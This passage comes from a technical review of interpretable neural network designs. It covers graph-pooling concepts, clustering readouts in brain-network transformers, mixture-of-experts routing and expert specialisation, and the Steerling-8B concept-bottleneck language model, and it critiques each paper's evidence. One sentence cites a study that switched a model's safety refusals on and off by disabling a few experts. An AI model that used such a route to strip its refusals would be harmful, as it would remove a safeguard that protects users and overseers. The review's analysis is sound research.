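| | DiffPool | 78.7 | 53.6 | 42.9 |
| | GCExplainer | 80.5 | 77.5 | 16.5 |
| | Atom features alone | – | 62.1 | – |
| Does it cross the blood-brain barrier? | HELP | 85.0 | 80.8 | 84.8 |
| | DiffPool | 82.0 | 77.1 | 0.0 |
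| | GCExplainer | 84.9 | 86.0 | 5.8 |
| | Atom features alone | – | 79.4 | – |

The rows for atom features are a useful baseline that earlier work had left out. On the blood-brain barrier task, a decision tree given only which atoms are present does nearly as well as one given HELP's concepts, so a completeness of 80.8% is not impressive. On the mutation task, HELP's concepts add about 12 points to the atoms. DiffPool's clusters are less informative than the atoms on both tasks, which fits Noutahi and colleagues' impression. Taking the largest share may exaggerate the problem, though, because the largest share is close to arbitrary when the shares are nearly uniform.

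HELP's design gives it an advantage on conformity. A concept that contains only single oxygen atoms is perfectly uniform, and several of HELP's concepts for the blood-brain barrier were single types of atom. The score can also be misleadingly low. On an artificial task where the best strategy was to merge everything into one concept, HELP solved the task but scored 0.

For the mutation task, Jürß and colleagues identified one concept as the NO₂ group and another as aromatic rings, both of which chemists know to affect mutagenicity. This match is encouraging because the network wasn't given either concept, but they judged it by inspecting examples. They didn't count how many NO₂ groups in the data ended up in the NO₂ concept, or how often that concept contained something else. They also report averages over three training runs, which don't show whether an NO₂ concept appeared in all three.

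### Brain regions and functional modules

Brain imaging should be a good test of whether clusters are meaningful, because neuroscientists have already grouped the brain's regions. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen across the brain over several minutes. Researchers divide the brain into a few hundred regions and correlate the signals of every pair. This produces a graph whose nodes are the regions and whose edges are weighted by the correlations. Regions whose activity rises and falls together form functional modules, such as the default mode network.

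In *Brain Network Transformer*, Kan, Dai and colleagues (2022) built a network that classifies people from such graphs. Each brain region starts with a list of its correlations with all the regions. A transformer updates these lists, and a step called the orthonormal clustering readout then divides each region among K clusters. To set a region's shares, the network takes the dot product of its updated list with each cluster's centre and applies a softmax to the resulting scores, as in slot attention. It then adds up the regions' features in each cluster according to their shares, as in DiffPool. A small neural network makes the prediction from all the clusters' totals. A reader can therefore see which regions went into a cluster, but not how much the cluster contributed to the prediction.

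The centres have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, like the prototypes in AMP. Kan and colleagues generate them at random and then make them perpendicular with a standard procedure. They also offer a proof that perpendicular centres make the shares as uneven as possible on average, which would help avoid uniform assignments. But the proof only compares angles up to 90 degrees, and centres that point in opposite directions give more uneven shares. For a region with features (1, 0), the perpendicular centres (1, 0) and (0, 1) give shares of 0.73 and 0.27, while the opposite centres (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give 0.88 and 0.12.

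The readout improved predictions. Kan and colleagues tested it by predicting autism among 1,009 people, about half of them autistic, and sex among 7,901 children. The table shows the probability, in percent, that the network ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other.

| How the transformer combines the regions | Autism | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Orthonormal clustering | 80.2 | 96.2 |
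| All regions' features side by side | 76.4 | 94.3 |
| DiffPool | 62.9 | 83.9 |

With enough clusters, random centres did about as well as perpendicular ones, so the accuracy is little evidence that the clusters are special.

Kan and colleagues concluded that the readout sorts regions into "potential functional modules", but they didn't compare its clusters with known modules. Instead, they compared the module labels with the attention in the transformer's first layer, averaged over the children in the test set, and judged from a picture that the two matched well. The match isn't direct evidence about the clusters, which come from a later step. It is also weak evidence about the attention, because regions in the same module already have similar correlations in the input, and the pattern could come straight from those.

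Kan and colleagues show heat maps of the average shares with K = 4, in which the regions appear to form clusters. They also report one measure, the average difference between the two classes' shares, which for boys and girls was 0.142 with perpendicular centres and 0.125 with random ones. The clusters therefore carry some information about the class, as expected after training, but this difference does not measure whether they match functional modules.

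The modules are also a weaker standard than they seem. Kan and colleagues say the existing labels are far from accurate, and cite a study with more than 100 ways of dividing the brain. With that many divisions, a picture of a model's clusters will probably resemble one of them.

### Later brain networks

The network in *Self-Clustering Graph Transformer Approach to Model Resting State Functional Brain Activity* (Thapaliya, Akbas and colleagues, 2025) uses each brain region's cluster memberships to help determine how that region attends to others, rather than to pool the regions. On 7,957 children, it predicted sex with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for a similar transformer without clusters.

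The researchers report that the clusters align with known networks such as the default mode network. Their evidence is one heat map of a learned table with 100 rows and seven columns, and they give no score for the alignment. They also chose seven clusters because a well-known scheme divides the brain into seven networks, so part of the agreement comes from that choice.

The heat map may have a more basic problem. Thapaliya and colleagues treat each of its 100 rows as a brain region, but in their equations, the table multiplies a region's position code, a list of 100 numbers that describes the region's place in the graph. If each number is the region's value on one of 100 patterns across the whole brain, as is usual for such codes, then each row belongs to a pattern, not a region. Finding a region's cluster would then require multiplying its code by the table first. The mix-up would be easy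 to miss because there are 100 regions and 100 patterns.

The 2026 *Edge-centric Brain Transformer* clusters the connections between regions. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-centric Brain Transformer*, argue that brain disorders often affect communication between regions more than the regions themselves. They adopt the orthonormal readout with 16 clusters but let training move the centres, so the clusters could drift together. To prevent this, they add a penalty:

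‖ SᵀS / ‖SᵀS‖ − I / √K ‖

S is again the table of shares, K is the number of clusters, I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when every node belongs wholly to one cluster and all clusters have the same size. In the four-node chain, it is 0 for the sharp assignment and 0.77 both for the uniform assignment and when all the nodes are in one cluster. It therefore catches both failures, while DiffPool's and GIP's penalties each catch only one.

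But the penalty is also 0 for the clusters {1, 3} and {2, 4}, which separate every pair of joined nodes and mix positive features with negative ones. The penalty therefore ensures that the clusters differ, but doesn't ensure that they are meaningful. Zhao and colleagues observe that several connections in each cluster have consistently high shares, and take this as a sign that the clusters are coherent and not arbitrary. But the penalty rewards high shares, so arbitrary clusters would probably have them too.

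On scans from 311 people, the network distinguished Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and normal ageing with 76.4% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for the Brain Network Transformer. The difference is much smaller than the variation between test folds, but the new network also did better on three other datasets. Replacing the clusters with a simple average made the network worse on all four.

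Zhao and colleagues present the clusters as heat maps, one for each diagnosis, but don't report how closely they match known networks. They base their comparison with earlier findings about each disease on the attention weights and the connections given to the model as input. They had selected those connections using statistical tests for differences between patients and controls in the training data, so it isn't surprising that the connections lie in regions that earlier studies had linked to the disease.

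### Plain clustering and repeated training

A high agreement score would not show that the network had learned anything. Many divisions of the brain into modules come from clustering the correlations between regions, and these networks take as input either the same kind of correlations or the signals used to compute them. Running k-means on the average correlation table, without a neural network, might therefore match the known modules just as well. A fair test would compute the NMI with the known modules for both the learned clusters and the k-means clusters, but none of the three brain papers does this. The learned clusters might score lower and still be useful, because a network that predicts autism need not reproduce modules unrelated to autism. In that case, though, researchers could not cite the known modules as evidence that the clusters are meaningful.

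It is also unknown whether different training runs produce the same clusters. The centres start from random values, so cluster 2 in one run need not match cluster 2 in the next. NMI ignores the names of the clusters, so it can be used to compare runs. All three teams trained their networks several times to report average accuracy, so they could have made this comparison, but they didn't publish one.

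Whether the clusters stay the same between training runs matters most to people who use these networks to study the brain. When You and colleagues redesigned Sum-of-Parts, the finding about which cosmic structures mattered more for which quantity reversed. If a brain network's clusters change as much between two training runs on the same scans, a cluster that seems to mark a disease may have appeared in one run by chance.

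## Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few experts

The graph networks that sort nodes into clusters are mostly research tools. Mixture-of-experts models also sort their input into groups, but companies run them at very large scale. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls the design the dominant choice for scaling large language models.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A transformer updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this feed-forward network with several, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few experts for each token.

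### One token and four experts

The router multiplies the token's list of numbers, x, by a learned table to get one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into weights gᵢ(x) that add up to 1. Only the k experts with the highest weights run, and the layer's output is

y = the sum of gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x) over the selected experts

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. In this invented example there are four experts, k is 2, and each output is a single number instead of a list.

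| Expert | Router's score | Weight | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.93 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | −1 | −0.24 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | not computed | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0.03 | not computed | 0 |

The layer's output is 1.69. Some models apply the softmax after dropping C and D, which would make the weights 0.73 and 0.27 and the output 1.92.

The routing record is a real assignment, because only the experts the router picks run. It meets the Guide Labs condition of nativeness, and anyone running the model can save it with almost no overhead. But it explains much less than a ProtoPNet score. The 1.93 is expert A's contribution to the sum in one layer. Every later layer processes that sum further, so the 1.93 isn't a contribution to the model's answer. The token's list also contains information from other tokens by the time it reaches the router. The record is also long. OpenAI's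 open model gpt-oss-20b uses four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, which makes 96 selections per token.

Engineers adopted routing to save computation. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites models that use only 2–15% of their parameters for each token. Such a model can have many more parameters than an ordinary one without needing much more computation.

### Why experts get equal shares

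A router trained only to predict well tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use of the experts. *BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) goes further, using an assignment algorithm that gives every expert the same number of tokens.

Balancing the number of tokens sent to each expert matters for accuracy. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) trained the Switch Transformer, a standard mixture-of-experts design, on Reddit comments with 64 experts in one layer. Without a balancing loss, its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, was 24.80, hardly better than the 24.90 of a model with no experts. With the best setting of the balancing loss, perplexity was 23.65.

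Topics don't occur equally often in text. Suppose 70% of tokens come from news, 20% from computer code and 10% from chemistry, and each token goes to one of three experts. If the load is perfectly balanced, each expert takes a third of the tokens. Two experts can't take all the news, so all three get some, and neither code nor chemistry is common enough to fill an expert.

Lasy and colleagues also argue that balancing the experts over a small batch (the set of texts a model processes in one training step) forces the router to spread each text's topic across all of them, since a single text is mostly about one topic. This argument is weaker for OLMoE, one of the two models they studied, because its batches contain four million tokens and therefore many topics. However, the training code might balance the experts over smaller portions of each batch.

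### What experts specialise in

Early studies found little sign that experts specialize in topics such as biology. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) recorded which experts their model selected in its first, middle and last layers for different parts of The Pile, a large collection of texts. To their surprise, they saw no obvious pattern by topic. *OpenMoE* (2024) reported that routing depended mostly on the token itself and very little on context. "Bank" would then go to much the same experts in a text about rivers as in one about loans.

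In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) studied six models and found that experts specialise in particular parts of speech, and that a token's path through the experts predicts its part of speech well.

Lasy and colleagues looked for finer patterns with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained on a finished model's internal numbers, that rewrites them as a few active features from a very long list. People can often name what a feature responds to. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted its selection. A language model described each feature, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 topics.

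If an expert handled a single topic, its 20 features would all fall under that topic. Features scattered at random would cover about 16.6 topics. In the deepest layer tested in each model, an expert's features covered an average of 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs". Lasy and colleagues suggest that such combinations are useful because two topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without much interference.

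One topic per expert is too strict a benchmark, though. Since gpt-oss-20b sends each token to four of 32 experts, even a tidy division of 50 equally common topics would give each expert about six. The main finding still holds in a weaker form, because the measured 11 is well above six and the six topics in a tidy division could be related. The experts are more coherent than chance but much less tidy than a division by subject.

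Lasy and colleagues also tested how well experts can be described in words. One language model wrote a description of an expert based on 45 features, and another used it to predict whether the router had selected that expert for highlighted tokens in new passages. These predictions had an F1 score of 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Predictions based on a list of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always answering "selected" would score 0.26. On gpt-oss-20b, when the language model predicted that the expert had been selected, it was right only about 47% of the time. The routing record is built into the model, but readers need a post-hoc method to learn what the experts mean, and the best descriptions still leave much of the routing unexplained.

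Herbst and colleagues are more optimistic. In the twelve models they tested, neurons inside experts responded to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in ordinary feed-forward networks did. The difference was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts. They also found that experts in OLMoE's late layers mostly perform narrow operations. An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, may receive tokens from texts on any subject. Sorting its inputs by topic would make it look incoherent, even though its function is clear.

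According to Lasy and colleagues, the descriptions in *The Expert Strikes Back* scored above 0.8 for most experts. But half of the test passages were positive, so always answering "selected" would have scored 0.67. The passages also came from the experts' strongest activations. On Lasy and colleagues' own test, where only 15% of passages were positive, the same method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE.

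*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports that models use the same group of experts, a "standing committee," whatever the domain. Two studies cited by Lasy and colleagues seem to conflict with this because they show that certain experts matter for a task, but they don't show that those experts do nothing else. One study removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code. The other switched safety refusals on and off by disabling a few experts.

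*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) counts an expert as exclusive to a language if that language dominates its routing frequency. This definition compares only languages, so an expert exclusive to Spanish may still handle many unrelated topics in Spanish.

### Routing by a fixed table

A model can work well even if the tokens sent to each expert don't form a meaningful group. Roller and colleagues replaced the learned router with a fixed table that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert before training begins, so the word "the" might always go to expert 12. They filled the table in several ways and compared the results on the Reddit data, again with 64 experts in one layer.

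| How the model picks the expert | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No experts | 24.90 |
| Learned router (Switch) | 23.65 |
| Table filled at random | 23.22 |
| Table filled so that experts get similar numbers of tokens | 23.16 |
| Table that puts similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Table that spreads similar tokens over different experts | 23.17 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |

The random table beat the learned router, and sending similar tokens to the same expert was worse than assigning tokens at random. Roller and colleagues suggest that sending similar tokens to different experts helps because these tokens need the finest distinctions.

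Learned routing did better than the table in some settings. With 16 experts in each of five layers, its perplexity was 23.00, against 23.21 for the table. It also did better on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 268,000 tokens. But Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, also found that a router with frozen random weights performed about as well as a learned one. They saw experts specialise by topic only when the router assigned whole sequences instead of single tokens, and even then the specialisation was weak.

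With a random table, the routing record is exact and easy to check, and it determines which parameters the model uses. But a reader learns from it only which token was there. Good performance is therefore no evidence that a model's groups are meaningful, as the bird classifier with car prototypes also showed. But the groups can't be completely arbitrary, since routing by position was no better than having no experts.

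In another test, Roller and colleagues routed each token according to the token that came next, the answer the model has to predict. Perplexity fell to 1.97. The vocabulary had 8,008 tokens, so each of the 64 experts covered about 125 possible answers, and the choice of expert nearly revealed the answer. A real router doesn't have the answer, but the test shows how much information a selection alone can carry. The graph network that signalled its answer with a green or violet node also used a selection to carry information.

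### Monet's 262,144 experts

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that developers typically optimise routing for balance, not meaning. Some researchers have redesigned the experts to make them readable. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONET* that ordinary experts cover unrelated concepts because there are too few of them. Their model, Monet, has 262,144 experts in every layer.

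Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet builds its experts from parts. In one version, each layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and each first half pairs with each second half to form 262,144 experts (512 × 512). The router scores the two kinds of half separately, and an expert's weight is the product of its halves' weights. Training includes a balancing loss and an "ambiguity" loss, which is 1 minus the largest weight, averaged over the two sets of halves. The ambiguity loss falls as the router puts more of its weight on a single half in each set.

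The loss in accuracy was small. At 1.4 billion parameters, the better of two versions averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.4% for an ordinary model of about the same size trained on the same amount of text. At about four billion parameters, the scores were 51.1% and 52.0%.

Park and colleagues show several experts with the tokens that activate them most, such as one for U.S. states and one for chemical compounds. "Bay" activates one expert in "Bay Area" and another in "Bayesian". They chose these examples and don't count how many of the 262,144 experts are equally clear. The label "Bay Areas" is doubtful, because seven of that expert's ten strongest tokens are the word "Water" in names such as "Portland Water Bureau".

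Removing experts gave better evidence. In a version of Monet trained on code, Park and colleagues deleted the experts that the router used mainly for one programming language. Deleting the Python experts reduced the share of Python problems that the model could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.1 points in five other languages. Deleting a language's own experts had the smallest effect for JavaScript, where the share fell by 9.1 points.

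In a similar test on 14 academic subjects, accuracy in the targeted subject fell by 0.4 to 5.5 points. It had little room to fall, since the model got only about 35% of these four-choice questions right and guessing would get 25%. Both tests concern sets of experts, and a set can matter mainly for Python even if nobody could say what any single expert in it does.

Park and colleagues also compared Monet with sparse autoencoders, which are trained after the model itself. They ran Gemma 2, a Google model, with some of its internal numbers replaced by a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Its average score fell from 57.1% to 47.3% or 33.7%, depending on which numbers they replaced. But researchers can leave the model unchanged and use the autoencoder only to study it. The drop then indicates how much of the model's computation the autoencoder's features miss.

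### MoE-X and the neurons inside experts

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept the number of experts at eight and tried to make the experts' neurons interpretable. In experiments with language models trained on chess games, they had found that neurons were easier to interpret when a layer had many of them and few were active at once. A mixture-of-experts layer is already partly like this, because the neurons in unselected experts are inactive.

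Their model, MoE-X, makes two changes. The first is to use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, inside each expert. In the chess model, this cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The second is a router that prefers the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons, which it estimates as

D × Φ(μ/σ)

D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated mean and spread of their inputs for this token, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If two experts each have 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1 gives about 325 active neurons in the first and a ratio of −2 gives about 47 in the second, so the router would choose the second. A reader can therefore see the rule behind each assignment, but the rule doesn't take topics into account.

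Chess is a useful test because the true state of the board is known. The coverage score measures how well the best neuron for each fact about the board detects that fact, averaged across the facts. The reconstruction score measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

| Model | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
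| Monet (better version) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X barely improved on Switch in coverage. It improved clearly in reconstruction, but nearly all of that gain came from ReLU, since the version with ReLU but without the new router scored 0.829. Both models' lead over the ordinary transformer may be partly due to size. Yang and colleagues matched the number of active parameters, so MoE-X and Switch each had 16,384 neurons per layer in total, compared with 4,096 in the ordinary transformer. This meant there were more neurons to choose from when calculating their coverage.

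On the chess test, Monet scored below the ordinary transformer. Yang and colleagues suggest that its experts can't work independently because different experts share halves of their weights. The test scored neurons, while Park and colleagues make claims about whole experts, so the result doesn't refute those claims. But the two main attempts at readable experts lack a shared test on which both do well.

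On ordinary text, Yang and colleagues had one language model describe each neuron and another use the description to predict which passages activate it. On this test, the small MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder trained on the small version of GPT-2, and the medium MoE-X beat it. Because the medium MoE-X is also a larger model, the second comparison doesn't separate the effect of design from that of size.

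On web text, the small MoE-X was less accurate than a Switch model of the same size, with a perplexity of 19.42 against 18.36, but the medium MoE-X was more accurate than its Switch counterpart, with 14.78 against 15.43. Running the small GPT-2 through its autoencoder raised perplexity from 22.83 to 31.60.

Both designs are small by current standards. The largest Monet has 4.1 billion parameters, and the largest MoE-X uses 555 million for each token. Unlike Steerling-8B, neither has units that are named in advance. A MoE-X explanation would be very long even if every neuron were perfectly clear. If each of the chess model's eight layers has about 166 active neurons, a reader would have to go through more than 1,300 neurons to explain one character of one move.

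## Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of named concepts

In a mixture-of-experts model, people have to work out after training what each expert does. A concept bottleneck model starts with the names. Koh and colleagues formalised the design in 2020. One network, φ, turns an input x into scores c for concepts that people have chosen and labelled, and a second function, ψ, predicts the answer y from those scores alone:

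c = φ(x), then y = ψ(c)

Training needs both kinds of label. For a bird classifier, these might be the species in each photograph and whether the bird has features such as a yellow beak or a forked tail. If ψ is linear, the answer is a weighted sum of concepts named before training.

The names can still mislead. Suppose a network gives "yellow beak" a score of 0.99 for one species and 0.91 for another. Both scores mean "yes" and agree with the labels. But if φ and ψ train together, φ can learn to produce this difference and ψ can learn to use it to tell the species apart. The explanation then cites a yellow beak, although both birds have one. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, called concept leakage, in 2021. Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train ψ on the true labels, which are only 0 or 1 and so can't encode the difference.

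A concept list can also leave out something the task needs. According to Gao and colleagues, strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy this way, so later designs add a side channel that carries other information to the predictor. The named concepts then explain only part of the prediction.

Both problems are harder for a language model because it needs concepts for almost anything people write about. Guide Labs released its attempt, the eight-billion-parameter Steerling-8B, in February 2026 and published a full report that summer.

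### Where the names come from

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built one with a pipeline called Atlas. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had the language model Mistral Small tag each chunk's topic, purpose and tone. This gave about 14 million different tags. They sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had Mistral Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.

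The final list has 33,732 concepts, including about 80 tones and 38 kinds of demographic reference. A smaller network then learned to assign these concepts to new text and labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

Mistral Small also rated the labels' relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. The smaller network's labels averaged 2.94 on new chunks. On samples that both people and Mistral Small rated, people's scores were about 0.4 points higher. Most labels are therefore relevant, but many fit only loosely, and Steerling-8B learned its concepts from them.

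Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people in two phases. In the first, nine annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in a concept's chunks. Across 100 concepts, they judged the words to form a recognisable idea in 55% of cases, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts, without knowing the names' source. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names borrowed from similar concepts.

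This is good evidence that Mistral Small names word lists well. But the annotators judged words from the training text, not anything inside Steerling-8B, so the study can't show that the model's unit for a concept represents what its name describes.

### How each score divides

At each position in a text, a language model's main network produces a hidden state h, which in Steerling-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. An output head multiplies h by a list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, a score that the model converts into a probability. Steerling-8B adds a concept layer just before this head, which writes h as three parts:

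h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the known concepts' learned vectors, each multiplied by that concept's activation, which is between 0 and 1. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and are learned by the model itself. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

Because the head is linear, every logit splits into the same three parts. In this invented example, the token is "rent":

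| Source | Activation | Effect on "rent" at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "tenancy law" | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Known concept "cookery" | 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Unknown concept 41,207 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Unknown concept 88,015 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Residual | – | – | 1.0 |

The logit is 9.0, of which known concepts contribute 1.6, unknown concepts 6.4 and the residual 1.0. In the finished model, up to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each logit. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so explaining why the model produced "rent" rather than "buy" would require comparing the contributions to both words' logits.

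The three parts always add up to h because the residual is defined as h minus the other two. The head therefore receives the same numbers it would receive without the concept layer. The sum would be exact even if the activations were random, so its exactness guarantees very little.

Training makes the model use its concepts, partly by randomly deleting some of the residual so that the model can't depend on it. One penalty makes the unknown concepts account for what the known ones leave out, and another discourages overlap between the two. Training also replaces the predicted known concepts with the true labels part of the time, which is a milder version of Koh and colleagues' remedy for leakage.

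Madsen and colleagues tested the effect of this replacement on a smaller model. A rating of how well the concepts' vectors matched their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5 when they phased the replacement out completely during the main stage of training, but rose to about 3.7 when they kept it half the time. The two versions predicted text equally well, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

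### Why a masked word is a fair absence

Steerling-8B learns to fill in masked tokens, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token. It works through a text in blocks of 64 tokens and fills in the tokens within each block in any order. During most of its training, the share of masked tokens varied between 5% and 95%.

This avoids the problem with blacked-out photographs, where a network may respond to the black squares themselves. For Steerling-8B, a masked token is a normal input that means nothing is known about that position. So if masking a word changes the output, the change comes from losing the word, not from an unfamiliar symbol. When Madsen and colleagues trained the model to follow instructions, they preserved this property by masking tokens in the user's messages as well as in the answers.

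Madsen and colleagues score input words less directly, using integrated gradients. This method moves in small steps from the mask's list of numbers to the word's list and averages how strongly the logit responds. Only the two endpoints occur in training, because the points between them are blends of a mask and a word. Masking the word and running the model again would avoid this problem. They don't report whether the two methods agree.

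Steerling-8B also retrieves training texts that resemble its output. The texts come from an index built with a different model, so a separate network translates Steerling-8B's hidden states into that model's format. Madsen and colleagues say that the retrieved texts are similar to the output but may not have caused it.

### What the concept layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer worsens prediction, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it. They used both next-token prediction and masking, with main networks of 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They then fitted curves showing how prediction error falls as computation grows.

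| Type of model | Fall in error for ten times more computation, without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 13% | 15% |
| Masking | 11% | 15% |

The concept list is the same size in every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model and 4% of Steerling-8B. The smallest models with concepts therefore perform unusually poorly, which makes their scaling curve steeper but doesn't mean that models with concepts learn faster. Still, there was no sign of a penalty that grows with scale.

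Madsen and colleagues describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the range is that wide only if Steerling-8B is included. The small models with concepts covered a 31-fold range, and Steerling-8B used almost 250 times more computation than any of them. Its error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models. The study doesn't include an eight-billion-parameter model without the layer, so any estimate of how much the layer increases error at that size is an extrapolation.

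The comparison with other teams' models is less direct. All of them used between 2 and 16 times more computation.

| Model | Base version, average of seven benchmarks (%) | Instruction-tuned version, average of six (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
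| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say that the base model comes within about 10% of the others on average. That is roughly right, but the best of the others leads it by almost 16 points, and the instruction-tuned version scores about a quarter below the average of its competitors. The competitors are also old models by the standards of late 2026.

Some of the gap comes from training problems unrelated to concepts. Late in the main stage of training, the team masked too many tokens, and the score on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. A shorter second stage with more mathematics and code raised it from about 30% to 46%. The benchmarks therefore show that a model with a concept layer can be reasonably capable, but not how much, if at all, the layer itself lowers the scores, because the model was also trained with less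 computation and a poor masking schedule.

### Whether larger models become easier to understand

The report claims that interpretability improves with scale. All four of Madsen and colleagues' measures of interpretability improved as computation increased, in both types of small model. The table also shows the results for Steerling-8B after each stage of training.

| Metric | What it measures | Better if | Main stage | Second stage | Instruction tuning |
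|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Errors in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Overlap between the known and unknown parts | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | Share of the logit from known and unknown concepts together | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | How well the tokens a concept favours fit its name, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

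The trends are useful because a larger network has more capacity to bypass its concepts, and by these measures it didn't. But Madsen and colleagues chose both the metrics and the concept list, and the metrics favour their design. The first two metrics are training losses, another part of the training pushes the third upwards, and larger models usually get better at whatever they are trained to do.

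The concept loss is especially hard to interpret because it averages over all 33,732 concepts, and the labelling network assigned only about eight to each chunk. A detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023, so 0.002 is not impressive. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, reports a more informative figure, a detection score of 96.2% on a measure where random guessing gets 50%.

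Known concept alignment is the most independent of the four metrics, because the main stage of training doesn't reward it directly. However, the judge is Mistral Small, which also named the concepts. The second stage of training also includes short phases that reward each concept for favouring its characteristic words, so this metric is partly a training target for the finished model too.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, found less improvement. It reported that as models grew, concept detection and the sharpness of each concept's influence on particular tokens stayed flat, while independence improved. The earlier design had no residual and the study used different measures, so its results don't contradict the later ones, but they show that the claim depends on what the team measures.

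The independence loss almost doubled after instruction tuning, so the version of the model that people would talk to separates its known and unknown concepts less cleanly than the base version.

### How much of a prediction has a name

Madsen and colleagues attribute between 85% and 89% of the logit to concepts, but this figure combines known (named) and unknown ones. In the "rent" example, the same formula gives 8.0 out of 9.0, or 89%, although the named concepts supply only 18%. The report gives no separate figure for the named concepts, which are the only ones a reader can understand without further work.

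*Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026) describes an outside user's test of the model at Classmethod, a Japanese technology company. For the sentence "Python is a popular programming language", known concepts accounted for 7–18% at each token and unknown concepts for most of the rest. These figures are only a rough indication, because they come from one short sentence and Morishige doesn't define the measure. If they are typical, more than four fifths of each prediction comes from unnamed parts.

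By Guide Labs' own figures, the residual supplies 11–15% of the logit, about as much as the named concepts in Morishige's test, although the software's download page calls it a "small correction term". When Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, was about 31% instead of 36%. But Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several tasks, so most of what those tasks need seems to pass through the concepts, named or not.

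People can try to name the unknown concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters. These concepts take part in the model's predictions, which is an advantage over features that a separate network extracts from a finished model. But someone has to check each name.

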